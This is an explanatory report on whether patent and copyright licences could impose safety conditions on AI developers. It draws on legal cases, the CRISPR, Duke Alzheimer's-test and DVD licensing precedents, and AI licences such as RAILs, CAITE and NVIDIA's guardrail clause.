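# Using licences to key research and hardware to impose safety conditions on AI developers

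## What is the proposal, and how does a licence give anyone leverage?

A licence is permission from the owner of a right to do something that the right would otherwise forbid, usually on stated terms. Most owners ask for money. Some also set conditions on conduct, such as letting a company use an invention for one purpose but not another, or letting programmers copy software only if they credit its authors. Some people worried about AI have suggested using licences to influence AI developers, the companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. The owner of a technology these companies need would license it only to those that accept safety conditions, which are terms that require or forbid certain actions for the sake of safety.

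The simplest published version is a short post on an online forum. It proposes a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose) that would acquire and license the rights to university breakthroughs capable of speeding up AI. Developers who took a licence would have to prioritise safety and spend some of any time the technology saved them on safety work. The post argues that developers neglect safety because they are in a hurry, so they would badly want a technology that saves time, and using it would leave room for the safety work they have been skipping. A university advance in data-transfer hardware prompted the idea. The post compares the proposed company to Qualcomm, which sells phone chips and licenses wireless patents to phone makers, and describes both as gatekeepers.

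One commenter asked what the company would do and why the world needed another AI company. The author replied that it would be an intermediary that held rights and decided who could use them, without training models, making chips or running data centres. Businesses like this exist, but the author left open the hard question of what the intermediary could do to a developer that takes the technology and ignores the terms.

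### The rights an intermediary could hold

The USPTO, the American patent office, sorts intellectual property into patents, trademarks, copyrights and trade secrets. Trademarks protect brands and hardly matter here.

A patent's owner can stop others from making, using, selling, offering for sale or importing an invention, and the USPTO puts the usual term at 20 years. In return, the inventor has to tell the public how the invention works. A US patent has effect only in the United States and its territories and possessions, according to *What is a Patent*, an American government guide. A developer that trained its models abroad, on machines built abroad, would therefore need no permission from an owner who held only a US patent.

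Copyright lets its owner control the copying, adaptation and distribution of a particular expression, such as the text of a program, but not the use of the idea behind it. A developer that studied a university's published code and wrote its own version from scratch would not need a copyright licence from the university.

A trade secret is valuable information that its holder keeps confidential, and the protection lasts only as long as the secrecy. This suits companies better than universities. Contreras (2022) explains in *Academic Technology Transfer*, a chapter of a law textbook, that universities insist on their researchers' right to publish and generally cannot waive it. So for university hardware, the relevant right is the patent.

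### What a licence grants

In a 1987 case reprinted in *License Grant and Scope* (Contreras, 2022), an American appeals court held that a patent licence is only a promise by the patent's owner not to sue the licensee. A company with one licence may still need the same promise from other owners whose patents cover the same product.

An owner can grant an exclusive licence to one company or non-exclusive licences to many. An exclusive licensee often receives the right to grant sublicences, which can pass on some or all of its permission to others, but no more than it has. Sublicensees depend on the main licence, because under American patent law a sublicence does not automatically survive when the main licence ends. A developer about to build a data centre around a sublicensed technology would therefore want a written agreement on what happens to its sublicence in that case.

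The owner can also use a field-of-use restriction to permit some purposes and not others. In the leading case, decided in 1938, Western Electric had licensed its amplifier patent to Transformer Company for amateur radio. Transformer also sold amplifiers for cinema projectors, and the Supreme Court held that these sales infringed the patent.

### Conditions and covenants

Western Electric could sue for infringement because Transformer had acted outside its licence. A licensee that breaks a condition loses its permission, so carrying on infringes the owner's right, but breaking a covenant, which is an ordinary promise in the licence, is only a breach of contract.

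Whether a violation is a breach of contract or copyright infringement matters a great deal to a licensor that wants safety instead of money. According to Google's *Contract and Copyright Remedies Available under Open Source Licenses*, a court normally remedies a breach of contract by awarding the sum that would put the licensor where it would have been had the licensee complied, and it orders the licensee to perform only if money is inadequate. For copyright infringement, a court can award up to $150,000 per work without proof of loss, forbid further use and impound copies. If a developer skips a safety test that its licence required, the licensor has lost no sales and may struggle to show any loss, so a contract claim for damages could be worth close to nothing.

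The most encouraging precedent is Jacobsen v. Katzer, decided in 2008. Jacobsen's group gave away software for programming the chips in model trains, under a licence that let anyone modify and distribute the files "provided that" they met requirements such as marking their changes. A rival allegedly used the files in its own product without credit. The trial court saw only a possible breach of contract and refused an injunction. The appeals court vacated that decision. It read "provided that" as creating a condition, and held that an owner who asks for compliance instead of money deserves "no less legal recognition". It added that damages for such a breach would be so speculative that the terms might mean little without an injunction. A safety licensor could make much the same argument.

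A later case, MDY v. Blizzard, is less helpful. Players of the online game World of Warcraft broke its terms of use by running a bot called Glider. The court held that the ban on bots was a covenant, so the players had not infringed copyright by breaking it. According to *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011), by the law firm Proskauer, a licensee infringes only by exceeding the scope of the licence in a way that involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. A developer that spent too little time on safety research would probably not meet this test and would face only a contract claim, even if the licence called the duty a condition.

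Both of these are copyright cases, but a patent owner may find this easier because a patent covers *use*. A licence could permit a developer to use an invention only in training runs that pass an agreed safety test. A run without the test would then arguably fall outside the permission, as the cinema amplifiers did. The forum proposal's first term, a general duty to prioritise safety, is hard to write this way because no particular use of the invention breaches it.

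### From the laboratory to the AI developer

AI developers would want a link that moved data between chips several times faster than existing ones. Large models train on thousands of chips at once, and the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

A professor and a doctoral student build the link with a federal grant. The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 lets their university keep the patent rights. Congress passed the Act because little federally funded research was reaching the market. By one estimate that Contreras cites, industry had licensed only 5 percent of the government's 30,000 patents. The researchers tell their university's technology transfer office, which patents and licenses inventions, about the link. The university reports it to the funding agency and then has two years to decide whether to keep the rights.

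The university can only keep rights it already has, though, and rights in an invention begin with the inventor. A Stanford researcher had signed a form saying he would "agree to assign" his inventions to the university. He later visited a company, Cetus, to learn a technique, and signed another form saying "do hereby assign" to Cetus whatever he invented through the visit. Cetus's form took effect at once, while Stanford's was only a promise to assign the rights later. When Stanford sued Roche, which had bought the relevant part of Cetus's business, the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the Bayh–Dole Act did not automatically give the university the rights to its researcher's invention. If the doctoral student in this story had spent a summer at a chip company, an intermediary would want to see what the student signed there.

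The office next evaluates the link, files for a patent and looks for a licensee, in the order given in COGR's *A Tutorial on Technology Transfer in U.S. Colleges and Universities*. Finding the licensee is often the hard part. George Mason University describes university inventions as often "embryonic" and of unproven market potential, and its search for licensees often starts with the inventors' suggestions. Hardware is harder to license than medicine. Murray (2021) explains in *University Technology Licensing Program Business Review Request*, a letter from the US Justice Department's antitrust division, that one patent can be very valuable in the life sciences, whereas a useful application in the physical sciences may take hundreds. A single university may not own enough of them to get a company to negotiate. The universities also reported that some companies would not pay for patented university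 technology even when they were already using it.

The intermediary would take an exclusive licence from the university, with the right to sublicense, and then offer non-exclusive sublicences to the companies that want the link. The programme in Murray's letter has the same structure. Fifteen universities, including Harvard, Caltech and Berkeley, planned to license selected patents exclusively to one jointly run body, which would sublicense them in packages. One of its areas was technology for storing, transmitting and analysing data on a large scale, which is close to the imaginary link. The department had no intention of challenging the plan, and the members announced its launch two days later, according to RPX's *DOJ Clears University Technology Licensing Program*. The corporate form in the forum proposal therefore has a precedent, but using it to set conditions on licensees' conduct is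 new. The universities' body collects royalties and was not designed to set such conditions.

Some lawyers dislike arrangements like this. Contreras and Jacob Sherkow use the term "surrogate" for a company that receives all of a university's rights in a technology, because it stands in for the university but lacks its public mission. A safety intermediary would have a public mission, though a different one from the university's.

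The university would set its own terms and keep the right to use the link in research. It would have to share any royalties with the inventors and put the rest, after expenses, into research or education, so an intermediary that accepted safety commitments instead of royalties would be giving up money meant for those uses and for the inventors. University licences also generally require the university's consent to sublicences and usually set milestones for bringing the invention to market. An intermediary that turned away every developer over safety terms would miss its milestones and could lose the licence. Some technology transfer offices would not welcome the approach. More than a hundred institutions have adopted licensing principles under which universities should be careful about working with patent aggregators, firms that collect patents from others, and a university might well see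 the intermediary as one.

Even if the university agrees, someone still has to turn a laboratory link into a product. Most failures happen at this stage, according to *The Bayh-Dole Technology Transfer Process* (2026), a chart from the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which defends the Act. For a chip link, a chip maker would normally do this work. The chip maker would then need the licence, but the safety conditions are for its customer, the AI developer. The forum proposal does not address this problem. Once the chip maker has made an authorised sale, the rule of patent exhaustion ends the owner's patent rights over the chips sold. The intermediary would therefore have to sign up the AI developer before the chips shipped, or persuade the chip maker to sell only to developers that had already signed.

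### A court order, a cancelled shipment or a locked chip

If a developer signs the licence, installs the chips and quietly drops its safety work a year later, the consequences depend on whether the intermediary's leverage comes from a legal right to exclude, control of physical supply or a technical lock in the hardware.

An intermediary that holds only a legal right has to sue to enforce it, and such suits can succeed. In June 2025 a Texas jury awarded $12.5 million against Samsung to Empire Technology Development, which sued as the exclusive licensee of University of Texas patents. But RPX's *Jury Awards $12.5M to Empire Technology Development* (2025) describes the award as a lump sum, and a leading AI developer could pay a sum like that and carry on as before. To change the developer's behaviour, the intermediary would want an injunction, which courts do not grant automatically. An intermediary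 would be a non-practising entity, an owner that licenses or sues but makes nothing itself, and this makes it harder to show that money cannot repair the harm. However, the Justice Department argued in a recent case that being a non-practising entity should not rule out a finding of irreparable harm, according to WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2025).

An intermediary that makes no products has an advantage in a patent suit, because the company it sues has nothing to countersue over. A commenter on *Patent trolling to save the world*, a forum post with a related idea, points out that large technology companies tend to answer a patent suit with patents of their own and settle by cross-licensing. The same commenter worries that a campaign of patent suits would push AI developers to patent, and so publish, inventions they now keep secret.

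The legal right also has to cover something that the developer can neither avoid nor use in secret. A commenter on *Could patent trolling delay AI timelines* who works on AI and holds software patents says that competitors can often tweak their way around a patented form of learning, and that the patent is "essentially useless" if they use it without disclosing the fact. Secret use is easier to detect in hardware, since the intermediary could buy a chip and take it apart. Whether the developer can avoid the patented hardware depends on its next best alternative. If the next fastest link is nearly as good, the developer loses little by refusing the licence, however it is drafted.

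A company that controls physical supply can enforce licence conditions without going to court. The maker of the link can refuse the developer's next order, and a company that rents out machines containing it can cut off access the same day. But any chips the developer already owns will keep working.

A technical lock can also control chips in the developer's own building. In a design called offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid, cryptographically signed permission, so whoever controls the signing key can stop the chip by letting the permission lapse. The chip maker has to build the lock in before sale, and the lock has to resist tampering by a well-funded owner with physical access to the chip.

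The forum proposal models its company on Qualcomm, which has both patents and a chip business. The proposed company would start with only patents. For the chips, it would need help from a manufacturer that makes its money selling them to the same developers the conditions would apply to.

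## Have licences been used to restrict harmful uses of a technology before, and did it work?

Patent owners in biotechnology have tried to control how companies use their inventions through patents alone. Their ethical licences forbid uses that the owner thinks harmful, even where the law allows them. Film studios and electronics companies built a stricter system for DVDs, in which manufacturers had to accept design rules before they could get the keys to unscramble discs.

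### The Broad Institute's gene-editing licences

CRISPR is a tool for disabling, replacing or inserting chosen pieces of DNA. The Broad Institute, a non-profit research centre, owns what many consider the foundational patents on it, although the University of California has challenged them. In September 2016 the Broad announced that it had licensed the patents to the seed company Monsanto. In *The rise of the ethical license*, Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues (2017) presented the deal as a model for other patent owners.

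Rozen, the Broad's chief business officer, publicly set out its terms for agriculture in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*. Licensees may not use the technology for gene drives, which spread a new gene through an entire wild species and could disrupt ecosystems. They may not use it to create sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy seed every year. They may modify tobacco only for research that is not aimed at selling tobacco, or to manufacture something else in the plant.

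Two years earlier the Broad had given Editas Medicine an exclusive licence to use CRISPR against human disease. Editas agreed not to modify human embryos or germ cells (sperm and eggs), where a change would pass to later generations. It also agreed not to modify animal cells to produce organs for transplant into people. Outsiders can read the *License Agreement* (2016) only because Editas had to file it with the American securities regulator as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and the company redacted the confidential parts.

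Guerrini and colleagues see four advantages in such terms over legislation and professional guidelines:

- Only the patent owner has to make up its mind, so it can act quickly. The owner is often the inventor too, and may see trouble coming before anyone else does.
- A licensor can sue over a breach and can write penalties into the licence. Most professional guidelines have no such force.
- The parties can fit the terms to one company's work, whereas statutes tend to be blunt.
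- A licensee that has negotiated the terms should be more willing to keep them.

They also see the length of a patent as an advantage, because it gives slow-moving legislators time to pass a law before the patent expires and the private restrictions end.

Licensing would be just as fast for AI, but it might not offer the same foresight. An intermediary that acquires its rights from a university did not invent the technology, so it would have to work closely with the inventors to know what the technology could do.

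The main barrier is lost income. Licensees generally get a discount for accepting restrictions, so a patent owner that imposes them earns less, and one that depends on its patent income may refuse to start "playing ethicist" with it.

Some owners will also be reluctant to make the moral judgements these licences require. Guerrini and colleagues ask how a licensor should weigh a technology for sequencing the DNA of native peoples who might oppose the research. Where opinion is divided, owners may write terms that undermine each other, or one may sell permission for a lucrative use that the others have banned.

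CRISPR seemed likely to have that last problem, because a seed company that disliked the Broad's terms might have hoped for easier ones from its opponent, the University of California. In 2016 DuPont was developing crops with Caribou Biosciences, a company co-founded by the university's Jennifer Doudna. When STAT (2016) asked whether the agreement allowed gene drives, a DuPont spokeswoman said the company was "unable to disclose" that.

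Instead, DuPont's seed business, Pioneer, approached the Broad for access to its patents, and the two agreed to offer a joint licence. According to the Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*, the licence keeps the Broad's bans on gene drives, sterile seeds and tobacco products. When it announced the deal, the Broad said the licence also included rights that Pioneer had obtained through Caribou and others. Seed companies wanted one licence that covered everything, so an owner of patents they needed could extend its conditions to other owners' patents. Pioneer's successor, Corteva, still offers the joint licence with the Broad.

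There is no public record of a breach of these terms or a lawsuit over them. This is only limited evidence that the terms worked, because the licensees gave up little by accepting the bans. According to Rozen, no company had ever sold sterile seeds, although the idea was decades old, and in 2000 a United Nations body had recommended a moratorium on developing them. An outsider would also find it hard to know what a company does in its own laboratory.

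The bans affect only those who need the Broad's permission and care about having it. Academic and non-profit researchers need no written licence, according to the Broad Institute's *Information about licensing CRISPR systems, including for clinical use*, although the Broad licenses no one to edit the human germline in the clinic. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. His punishment, a three-year prison sentence, came from a Chinese criminal court.

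### Duke University's Alzheimer's patents

Duke University had to enforce its licence terms. In 1993 a team there led by the neurologist Allen Roses linked a variant of the APOE gene to late-onset Alzheimer's disease. People with two copies of the variant have a much higher risk, but many carriers never develop the disease, and about half of patients do not carry the variant. Professional bodies advised against testing healthy people, who could do nothing about a bad result.

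Duke obtained three patents on testing for the link and licensed them exclusively to Athena Diagnostics. The fullest account of what followed is Skeehan, Heaney and Cook-Deegan's *Impact of gene patents and licensing practices on access to genetic testing* (2010). Their case study also appears in *Gene Patents and Licensing Practices and Their Impact on Patient Access* (2010), a report by SACGHS, a committee that advised the US health secretary. Roses told Skeehan and colleagues that the licence allowed the test only for patients already diagnosed with dementia. Duke chose a single licensee because "we felt that we could monitor the activity better with one license".

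Nobody outside the deal has confirmed those terms. The case study came from a research centre at Duke, but Duke's licensing office did not answer the ten written questions the centre's researchers sent. Athena did not answer either.

In February 2008 a Philadelphia start-up, Smart Genetics, announced an agreement with Athena to sell the test directly to the public. Customers of its "Alzheimer's Mirror" posted a saliva sample and received their results in a phone session with a genetic counsellor, at first for $399 and later for $249. Roses told Duke that he understood the licence to rule this out. A Duke official told *Nature* that he had raised this with Athena many times, and Stanford Law School's *Using Patents as a Gavel* describes repeated correspondence with Smart Genetics as well. The company had closed by October, without a lawsuit.

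This is the clearest case of an ethical licence stopping a use of a technology, but it also shows how such a licence can fail. Duke had relied on a single licensee, Athena, to limit how the test was used. Athena stood to earn money from wider testing, and it had given Smart Genetics access to the test. It would not tell *Nature* whether it agreed with Duke's reading of the licence.

Closing Smart Genetics did not end predictive testing. McCaffrey (2008) reported that consumers could still learn their APOE status from 23andMe in California and deCODE in Iceland. Duke had no patent in Iceland. A website called Graceful Earth, which also sold herbal supplements and pet hair analysis, offered an Alzheimer's risk test for $280 with no mention of counselling and no sign of a licence. Smart Genetics had been the only one of these sellers to include counselling, and Duke could easily act against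 it because it had taken a sublicence.

The patents were also easy to sidestep. They covered the gene's link with Alzheimer's, not the gene itself, so a laboratory could lawfully run the same test to assess the risk of heart disease. SACGHS noted that if someone then used the result to judge the risk of Alzheimer's, the patent owner would struggle to find out.

Athena also enforced the patents in the usual commercial way, sending letters that told other laboratories, including one at the University of Pennsylvania, to stop testing. *Observations from studies of patenting and licensing practices* (Cook-Deegan, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2013) reports that nine laboratories left the markets for Alzheimer's and breast-cancer gene tests, where Athena and Myriad were enforcing patents. Athena was supposed to observe Duke's ethical restriction, but the arrangement also gave it a near-monopoly.

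It is unclear how much the restriction achieved. SACGHS concluded that the exclusive licence kept testing within professional standards while fear of mass screening was high. But it also cited research suggesting that the public had little interest in such an inconclusive test. And McGill University's health centre in Montreal had offered the test only on a doctor's referral since 1993, twelve years before Canada granted Duke a patent. Much of the restraint may therefore have come from professional norms.

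In 2011, when 23andMe announced an Alzheimer's risk report, Roses told a reporter that Duke held an active patent with "well-defined rules" requiring a doctor to certify cognitive impairment. Stanford Law School reads this as a warning to 23andMe. The Supreme Court soon weakened the threat. *Sorry you asked?* (Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Court struck down patent claims to methods based on laws of nature in *Mayo* (2012) and to DNA molecules that match natural sequences in *Myriad* (2013). Neither case involved Duke, but after *Mayo* a patent on the link between a gene and a disease looked doubtful. A licensor can impose its rules only while the underlying right holds up, and patents on AI methods face similar doubts.

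### Copy protection for DVDs and digital video

Film studios wanted to sell DVDs that were hard to copy, so they scrambled the discs with a system called CSS. A player needs secret keys to unscramble them. The DVD Copy Control Association, which represents studios and makers of electronics and computers, licenses the keys and the technology. A similar system, HDCP, protects video on the digital cable between a player and a television. An Intel subsidiary licenses the HDCP keys and patents, and a player will not send protected video to a screen that lacks a valid key.

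The licensors used the keys to control how manufacturers designed their products. Licences of this type contain compliance rules and robustness rules. Compliance rules set out what a product may do with a film, such as which sockets may carry the picture and whether the owner can record it. Robustness rules set out how hard the product must be to tamper with. For instance, a manufacturer might have to prevent people from extracting the keys with ordinary tools. Without robustness rules, a manufacturer could sell a player that obeyed every compliance rule when it was bought but let any customer turn the restrictions off afterwards.

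The technical protection did not last. In 1999 programmers published DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs, and in 2010 someone posted the master key for HDCP online. The DVD association sued people who had put DeCSS on the web, arguing that they were spreading its trade secrets. A California appeals court ruled against it in one of these cases in 2004, because so many people already had the program that little secrecy was left.

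Established manufacturers kept signing the licences even after the secrets leaked, partly because American law has since 1998 banned the sale of devices for getting round copy protection, so they could not safely build a player that used a leaked key. A leading AI developer is also a large company that is easy to find and sue, but no comparable statute would stop it from using a safety-licensed technology by another route.

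The DVD association's dispute with Kaleidescape is a good test of how well a licensor can enforce design rules against a licensee. Kaleidescape, which had taken the CSS licence, sold expensive home servers that copied a customer's DVDs to a hard drive and played them in any room without the disc. The association sued in 2004 for breach of contract, arguing that its rules required the disc to be in the machine during playback.

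Kaleidescape won the first trial in 2007. The judge held that the contract did not include the technical document containing the rules, which the company had received only after signing. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2009. In 2012 the trial court ordered Kaleidescape to stop selling the servers, but the company appealed and kept selling them. The two sides settled in 2014, and Kaleidescape agreed to stop selling the disputed products later that year.

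This case is somewhat encouraging for a safety licensor. The association sued for breach of contract, not infringement, and still won a court order to stop the breach. It had prepared by having licensees agree that a breach would cause irreparable harm. But the case took ten years, and an AI developer could train many generations of models in that time.

### Forbidding a use and requiring an effort

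Monsanto accepted licence terms that banned things it was not selling, Smart Genetics lost its main product and closed, and Kaleidescape, whose whole business was at stake, fought its terms for a decade. An AI developer would presumably accept a ban on a use it never planned. But a condition that slowed its next model would affect its main business, and the licensor should expect a response closer to Kaleidescape's.

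The Broad Institute and Duke also gave legal force to rules that many people in the field already accepted. The Broad's *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations* describe its restrictions as resting on current scientific knowledge and "societal consensus", and Duke's restriction matched the advice of the professional bodies. An AI licensor would find less agreement on what a careful developer must do.

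The bigger difference is that the forum proposal would require an AI developer to keep working on safety month after month, whereas a seed company keeps its promise by never making a gene drive. No term in the Broad, Duke or DVD licences requires such ongoing work. The DVD robustness rules come closest, since they require engineering work, but the licensor can judge the result by examining the finished player.

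Some patent owners have asked researchers or companies to take specific actions. Kevin Esvelt, a scientist at MIT, planned to use his gene-drive patents against academics who did not disclose their research plans and the safety and ethical issues those plans raised. Other licensors have required companies to develop a product and distribute it to people who would otherwise go without. In each case the owner can check whether the requirement was met, for example by looking for a published plan or a product on sale. A licensor could similarly check whether an AI developer had published safety tests before releasing a model, but a duty to prioritise safety would leave the licensor with nothing definite to check.

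### Private rules without public control

One objection to restricting technology through patent licences is that nobody elected the patent owner. *Biotechnology, health and patents as private governance tools* (McMahon, 2020) compares some patented inventions to a river. Whoever controls the water upstream affects everyone below, so the law limits what landowners may do with it. Patent owners face few such limits. European patent offices can refuse a patent on moral grounds, governments can sometimes force an owner to license, and opponents can challenge a patent in court, but McMahon finds that these measures do little to constrain owners in practice. *Patents over 'technologies' related to how we treat, use, and modify* (McMahon, 2025) adds that no overarching legal framework obliges owners to consider bioethics when they license or enforce a patent. McMahon is writing about health, but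 the same concern would apply to an intermediary that held something every AI developer needed.

The Duke case shows why this matters, because Duke's moral judgement was open to dispute. Early results from a trial suggested that telling people their APOE status did not harm their psychological well-being. The information also seems to have been useful, since almost 17 percent of those who tested positive changed their long-term care insurance within a year, compared with about 2 percent of those who tested negative. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed 23andMe to sell a genetic risk report for late-onset Alzheimer's directly to consumers. The regulator had more evidence than Duke had in 2008, but it permitted much the same service that Duke had worked to shut down.

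Guerrini and colleagues reply that private restrictions should complement public rules, not replace them. They ask owners to publish their restrictions and the reasons for them, even if the licence price stays confidential. Ebrahim (2025), in *Bioethics of Patents and Licensing*, would go further and base the restrictions on established principles of bioethics instead of the owner's own views. In countries with religious law, Ebrahim would take the principles from that law. This would make the restrictions less arbitrary where a society broadly agrees, but it would help little on questions that still divide people.

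McMahon's argument also partly defends ethical licences against the charge that they lack accountability. On McMahon's view, a patent gives its owner governing power however the owner uses it. An owner that licenses to whoever pays most also decides how a technology develops, without being accountable to anyone. The lack of accountability is therefore no reason to prefer a licence without ethical terms, although it is a good reason to want those terms made public.

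The Broad published its agricultural restrictions and the reasons for them, after consulting outside experts whom Rozen does not name. Duke's terms became public through an inventor's emails and a few remarks to the press. A patient who wanted the test could not have found out exactly what Duke had forbidden, or whom to ask to change the terms.

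## Which licensing schemes have been proposed or adopted for AI?

Duke negotiated its terms in private with one company. Most AI licences, by contrast, are public documents that offer everyone the same terms for code, data or a model that anyone can download for free. People accept the terms by using the work, so nobody has to negotiate, but the owner usually does not know who the users are.

### A safety licence that spreads

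Richard Stallman wrote the GNU General Public License (GPL) to keep software free for its users to run, study, change and share. A company that distributes a program containing any GPL code must release the whole program under the GPL. A requirement that anything built on the licensed work carry the same terms is called copyleft. Programmers also call the GPL "viral" because its terms apply to every later program that includes the code.

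Vendrov and Kozak, in *A Viral License for AI Safety*, wanted safety obligations to spread in the same way. AI researchers mostly build on one another's code and models, and they release almost all of it under permissive licences, which let others do nearly anything with it. If they switched to a viral safety licence, whoever built the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities, would probably have used some of their work and would owe the safety duties attached to it. The post suggests several duties:

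- An outside organisation audits the developer's safety.
- Before releasing a model, the developer shows it to an independent safety researcher, or gives the community a week's notice and a detailed description.
- The developer follows a fixed list of good practices, such as attacking its own model to find weaknesses.
- A developer that becomes very successful gives away some of its earnings.
- A developer that falls behind a safety-conscious rival close to AGI stops competing and helps the rival, as OpenAI's charter promises.

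Vendrov and Kozak would add broad principles, such as protecting human rights, but keep them clearly separate from the enforceable clauses. A committee of respected people in AI safety and policy would decide whether someone had broken the licence. Owners could then sue, and after a very serious breach everyone in the scheme might have to stop publishing work based on the licensed code.

Vendrov and Kozak also wanted the licence to improve over time, since many safety measures have not been invented yet. The GPL lets users choose to follow a later version. A safety licence could make the latest version binding on everyone, though they admit that this would probably deter people.

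One commenter thought the GPL's history counted against the idea, because large companies carefully avoid GPL code and write their own versions, and the big technology companies have more than enough engineers to do the same in AI. Vendrov replied that the GPL threatens a company's ability to sell closed software at all, whereas most of the safety clauses would add only a small overhead. The commenter largely accepted this, but the reply works only for the clauses that add little overhead. A company asked to give away its earnings or help a rival would have good reason to write its own code, and Vendrov conceded that companies might fear the updating clause as much as they fear the GPL.

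The GPL's copyleft duty applies only to those who distribute a program. This gap matters more for AI than for most software, because a developer can keep its model on its own servers and sell access without distributing it. A safety licence would therefore have to cover use as well as distribution. The Affero GPL, a stricter licence based on the GPL, already covers software that people use over a network, but Vendrov described it as even less welcome to big companies.

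The post ended by asking someone to draft the terms and set up an organisation to enforce them.

### One enforcer for many owners

In 2023, Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE) in *Science*. Many owners would release their models and training data free of charge under copyleft terms, and all of them would hand enforcement to a single body. Schmit and Wagner liken this body to a patent troll, a firm that buys up rights and sues for profit, but call it a "troll for good". *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights*, their article in Undark, gives enough detail to infer how the body might handle a breach.

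Suppose a university releases a collection of videos under a CAITE licence that requires users to label any AI-generated video. A start-up trains a model on the collection, so the same terms apply to the model. An advertising agency then uses the model to make unlabelled videos of real people. Even if the university never found out, the enforcement body might learn of the videos from a whistleblower, or from the agency itself if the body reduced penalties for self-reporting. It could warn the agency, publish guidance on labelling, or impose a fine. If the problem lay in the model itself, the body could recall it. If the agency refused to comply, the body would sue, using the rights the university had given it.

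Several of these steps would be hard in practice. A recall cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. A private body has no general power to fine anyone, so it would need a statute or a licence term under which users agreed to pay. The right to sue is also hard to transfer on its own. In *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005), an American appeals court held that someone who had acquired a claim for copyright infringement, but no exclusive right in the work itself, could not sue. The body would probably have to take an exclusive licence from each owner, which would make it much like the intermediary in the forum proposal.

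Schmit and Wagner expect CAITE to grow because each owner that joins adds to the shared stock of models and data, and companies that stay out lose access to it. This is plausible for a start-up with little data of its own. The leading developers would lose much less by staying out, because they can pay for data and train their own models. CAITE might therefore govern mainly the companies that worry safety advocates least.

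The article doesn't specify who would run the body or where it would be based. Under its proposal, a community that includes people affected by AI as well as those who build it would choose the ethical standards. CAITE's main advantage over the forum proposal is that it would pool many small rights. A single dataset gives its owner hardly any leverage, and few university researchers could afford to sue a large company over one.

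### Responsible AI Licences

Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, are already widely used. They contain behavioural-use clauses, which list things the user may not do with a model, such as spreading false information to harm someone. The most common variety, OpenRAIL, lets people use, change and share a model freely as long as they obey these restrictions and pass the same restrictions on to the next user. RAILs are ethical licences like the Broad Institute's, but they apply to anyone who downloads the model.

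Responsible AI licences (RAILs) spread quickly at first. Open Future's *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* found that OpenRAIL licences rose from 0.5 percent to 7 percent of licensed repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, between September 2022 and January 2023. By 2025, 12.1 percent of models used some form of RAIL and 61.5 percent used an open-source licence, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025). The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) ranked OpenRAIL third in May 2026, behind the permissive Apache and MIT licences.

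These percentages make RAILs look more common than they are. RedMonk found that almost 70 percent of the models on Hugging Face have no licence, so the 2025 figures presumably count only models that have one. In that case, RAILs cover around 4 percent of all models on the site. Several of the best-known families of downloadable models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral and Microsoft's Phi, have been released under open-source licences with no behavioural clauses.

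Licence terms also tend to get lost as people build on the models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. When developers built a model into an application, 35.5 percent of the time they dropped restrictive clauses by putting a permissive licence on the result. Some of this may be carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues also built a prototype program that checks for conflicts between licences, and it could resolve 86.4 percent of those it found in applications. But the program only compares licences, so it cannot detect whether someone is using a correctly labelled model to spread lies.

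That kind of breach is much harder to find, and *New Tools are Needed* argues that owners lack good ways to track whether users obey the licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) says that "a restrictive license is not enforcement" and advises owners who need compliance to add a contract or to control who gets access. An intermediary dealing with a handful of large AI developers could do both, unlike the owner of a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

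### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) restrict what people do with a model. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, also publishes its own models, and for a time it tried to protect their safety features through its licence terms. Anyone who disabled a model's guardrails automatically lost the right to use that model.

An early version of NVIDIA's Open Model License, published in June 2024, did not mention guardrails in its conditions of use (NVIDIA, 2024). By April 2025 NVIDIA had added a clause that ended users' rights if they bypassed, disabled or weakened any "safety guardrail" in the model, with no exceptions. Read literally, this would have applied to a company that replaced NVIDIA's filter with a better one. In October NVIDIA (2025) relaxed the clause so that users kept their rights if they installed a "substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use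 case".

NVIDIA's clause against removing guardrails was better drafted than a general duty to prioritise safety, because NVIDIA made the whole licence explicitly conditional on compliance. Removing a guardrail also often means altering the model, which would give the clause the link to copyright that the World of Warcraft ban on bots lacked.

NVIDIA later dropped the clause protecting guardrails. It was missing from the separate licence issued in December for the Nemotron family of models (NVIDIA, 2025) and from the general licence released the following April (NVIDIA, 2026). The general licence also removed the earlier requirement to follow the company's ethics terms and made the permission irrevocable. Both new licences still end permission for anyone who sues over patents or copyright in the model.

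In May, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced that NVIDIA would use the foundation's permissive OpenMDW licence for future releases in four of its model families. The foundation described this as part of a move away from restrictive terms and a confusing variety of licences. NVIDIA released *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) under the OpenMDW licence in August. The guardrail rule remains in some licences, such as the NVIDIA Community Model License, and models released under the October terms presumably remain subject to those terms.

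NVIDIA earns most of its money from chips, so it gains when more people run AI models and has little reason to deter them with licence conditions. A public benefit company would not have that motive to avoid conditions. But its licensees would still compare its terms with the alternatives, and many AI models are available with no safety terms.

### Does anyone own a model's weights?

Someone who downloads a model is mainly downloading its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. RAILs and NVIDIA's licences are based on the assumption that the company that trained a model owns rights in its weights, but Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt this in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024).

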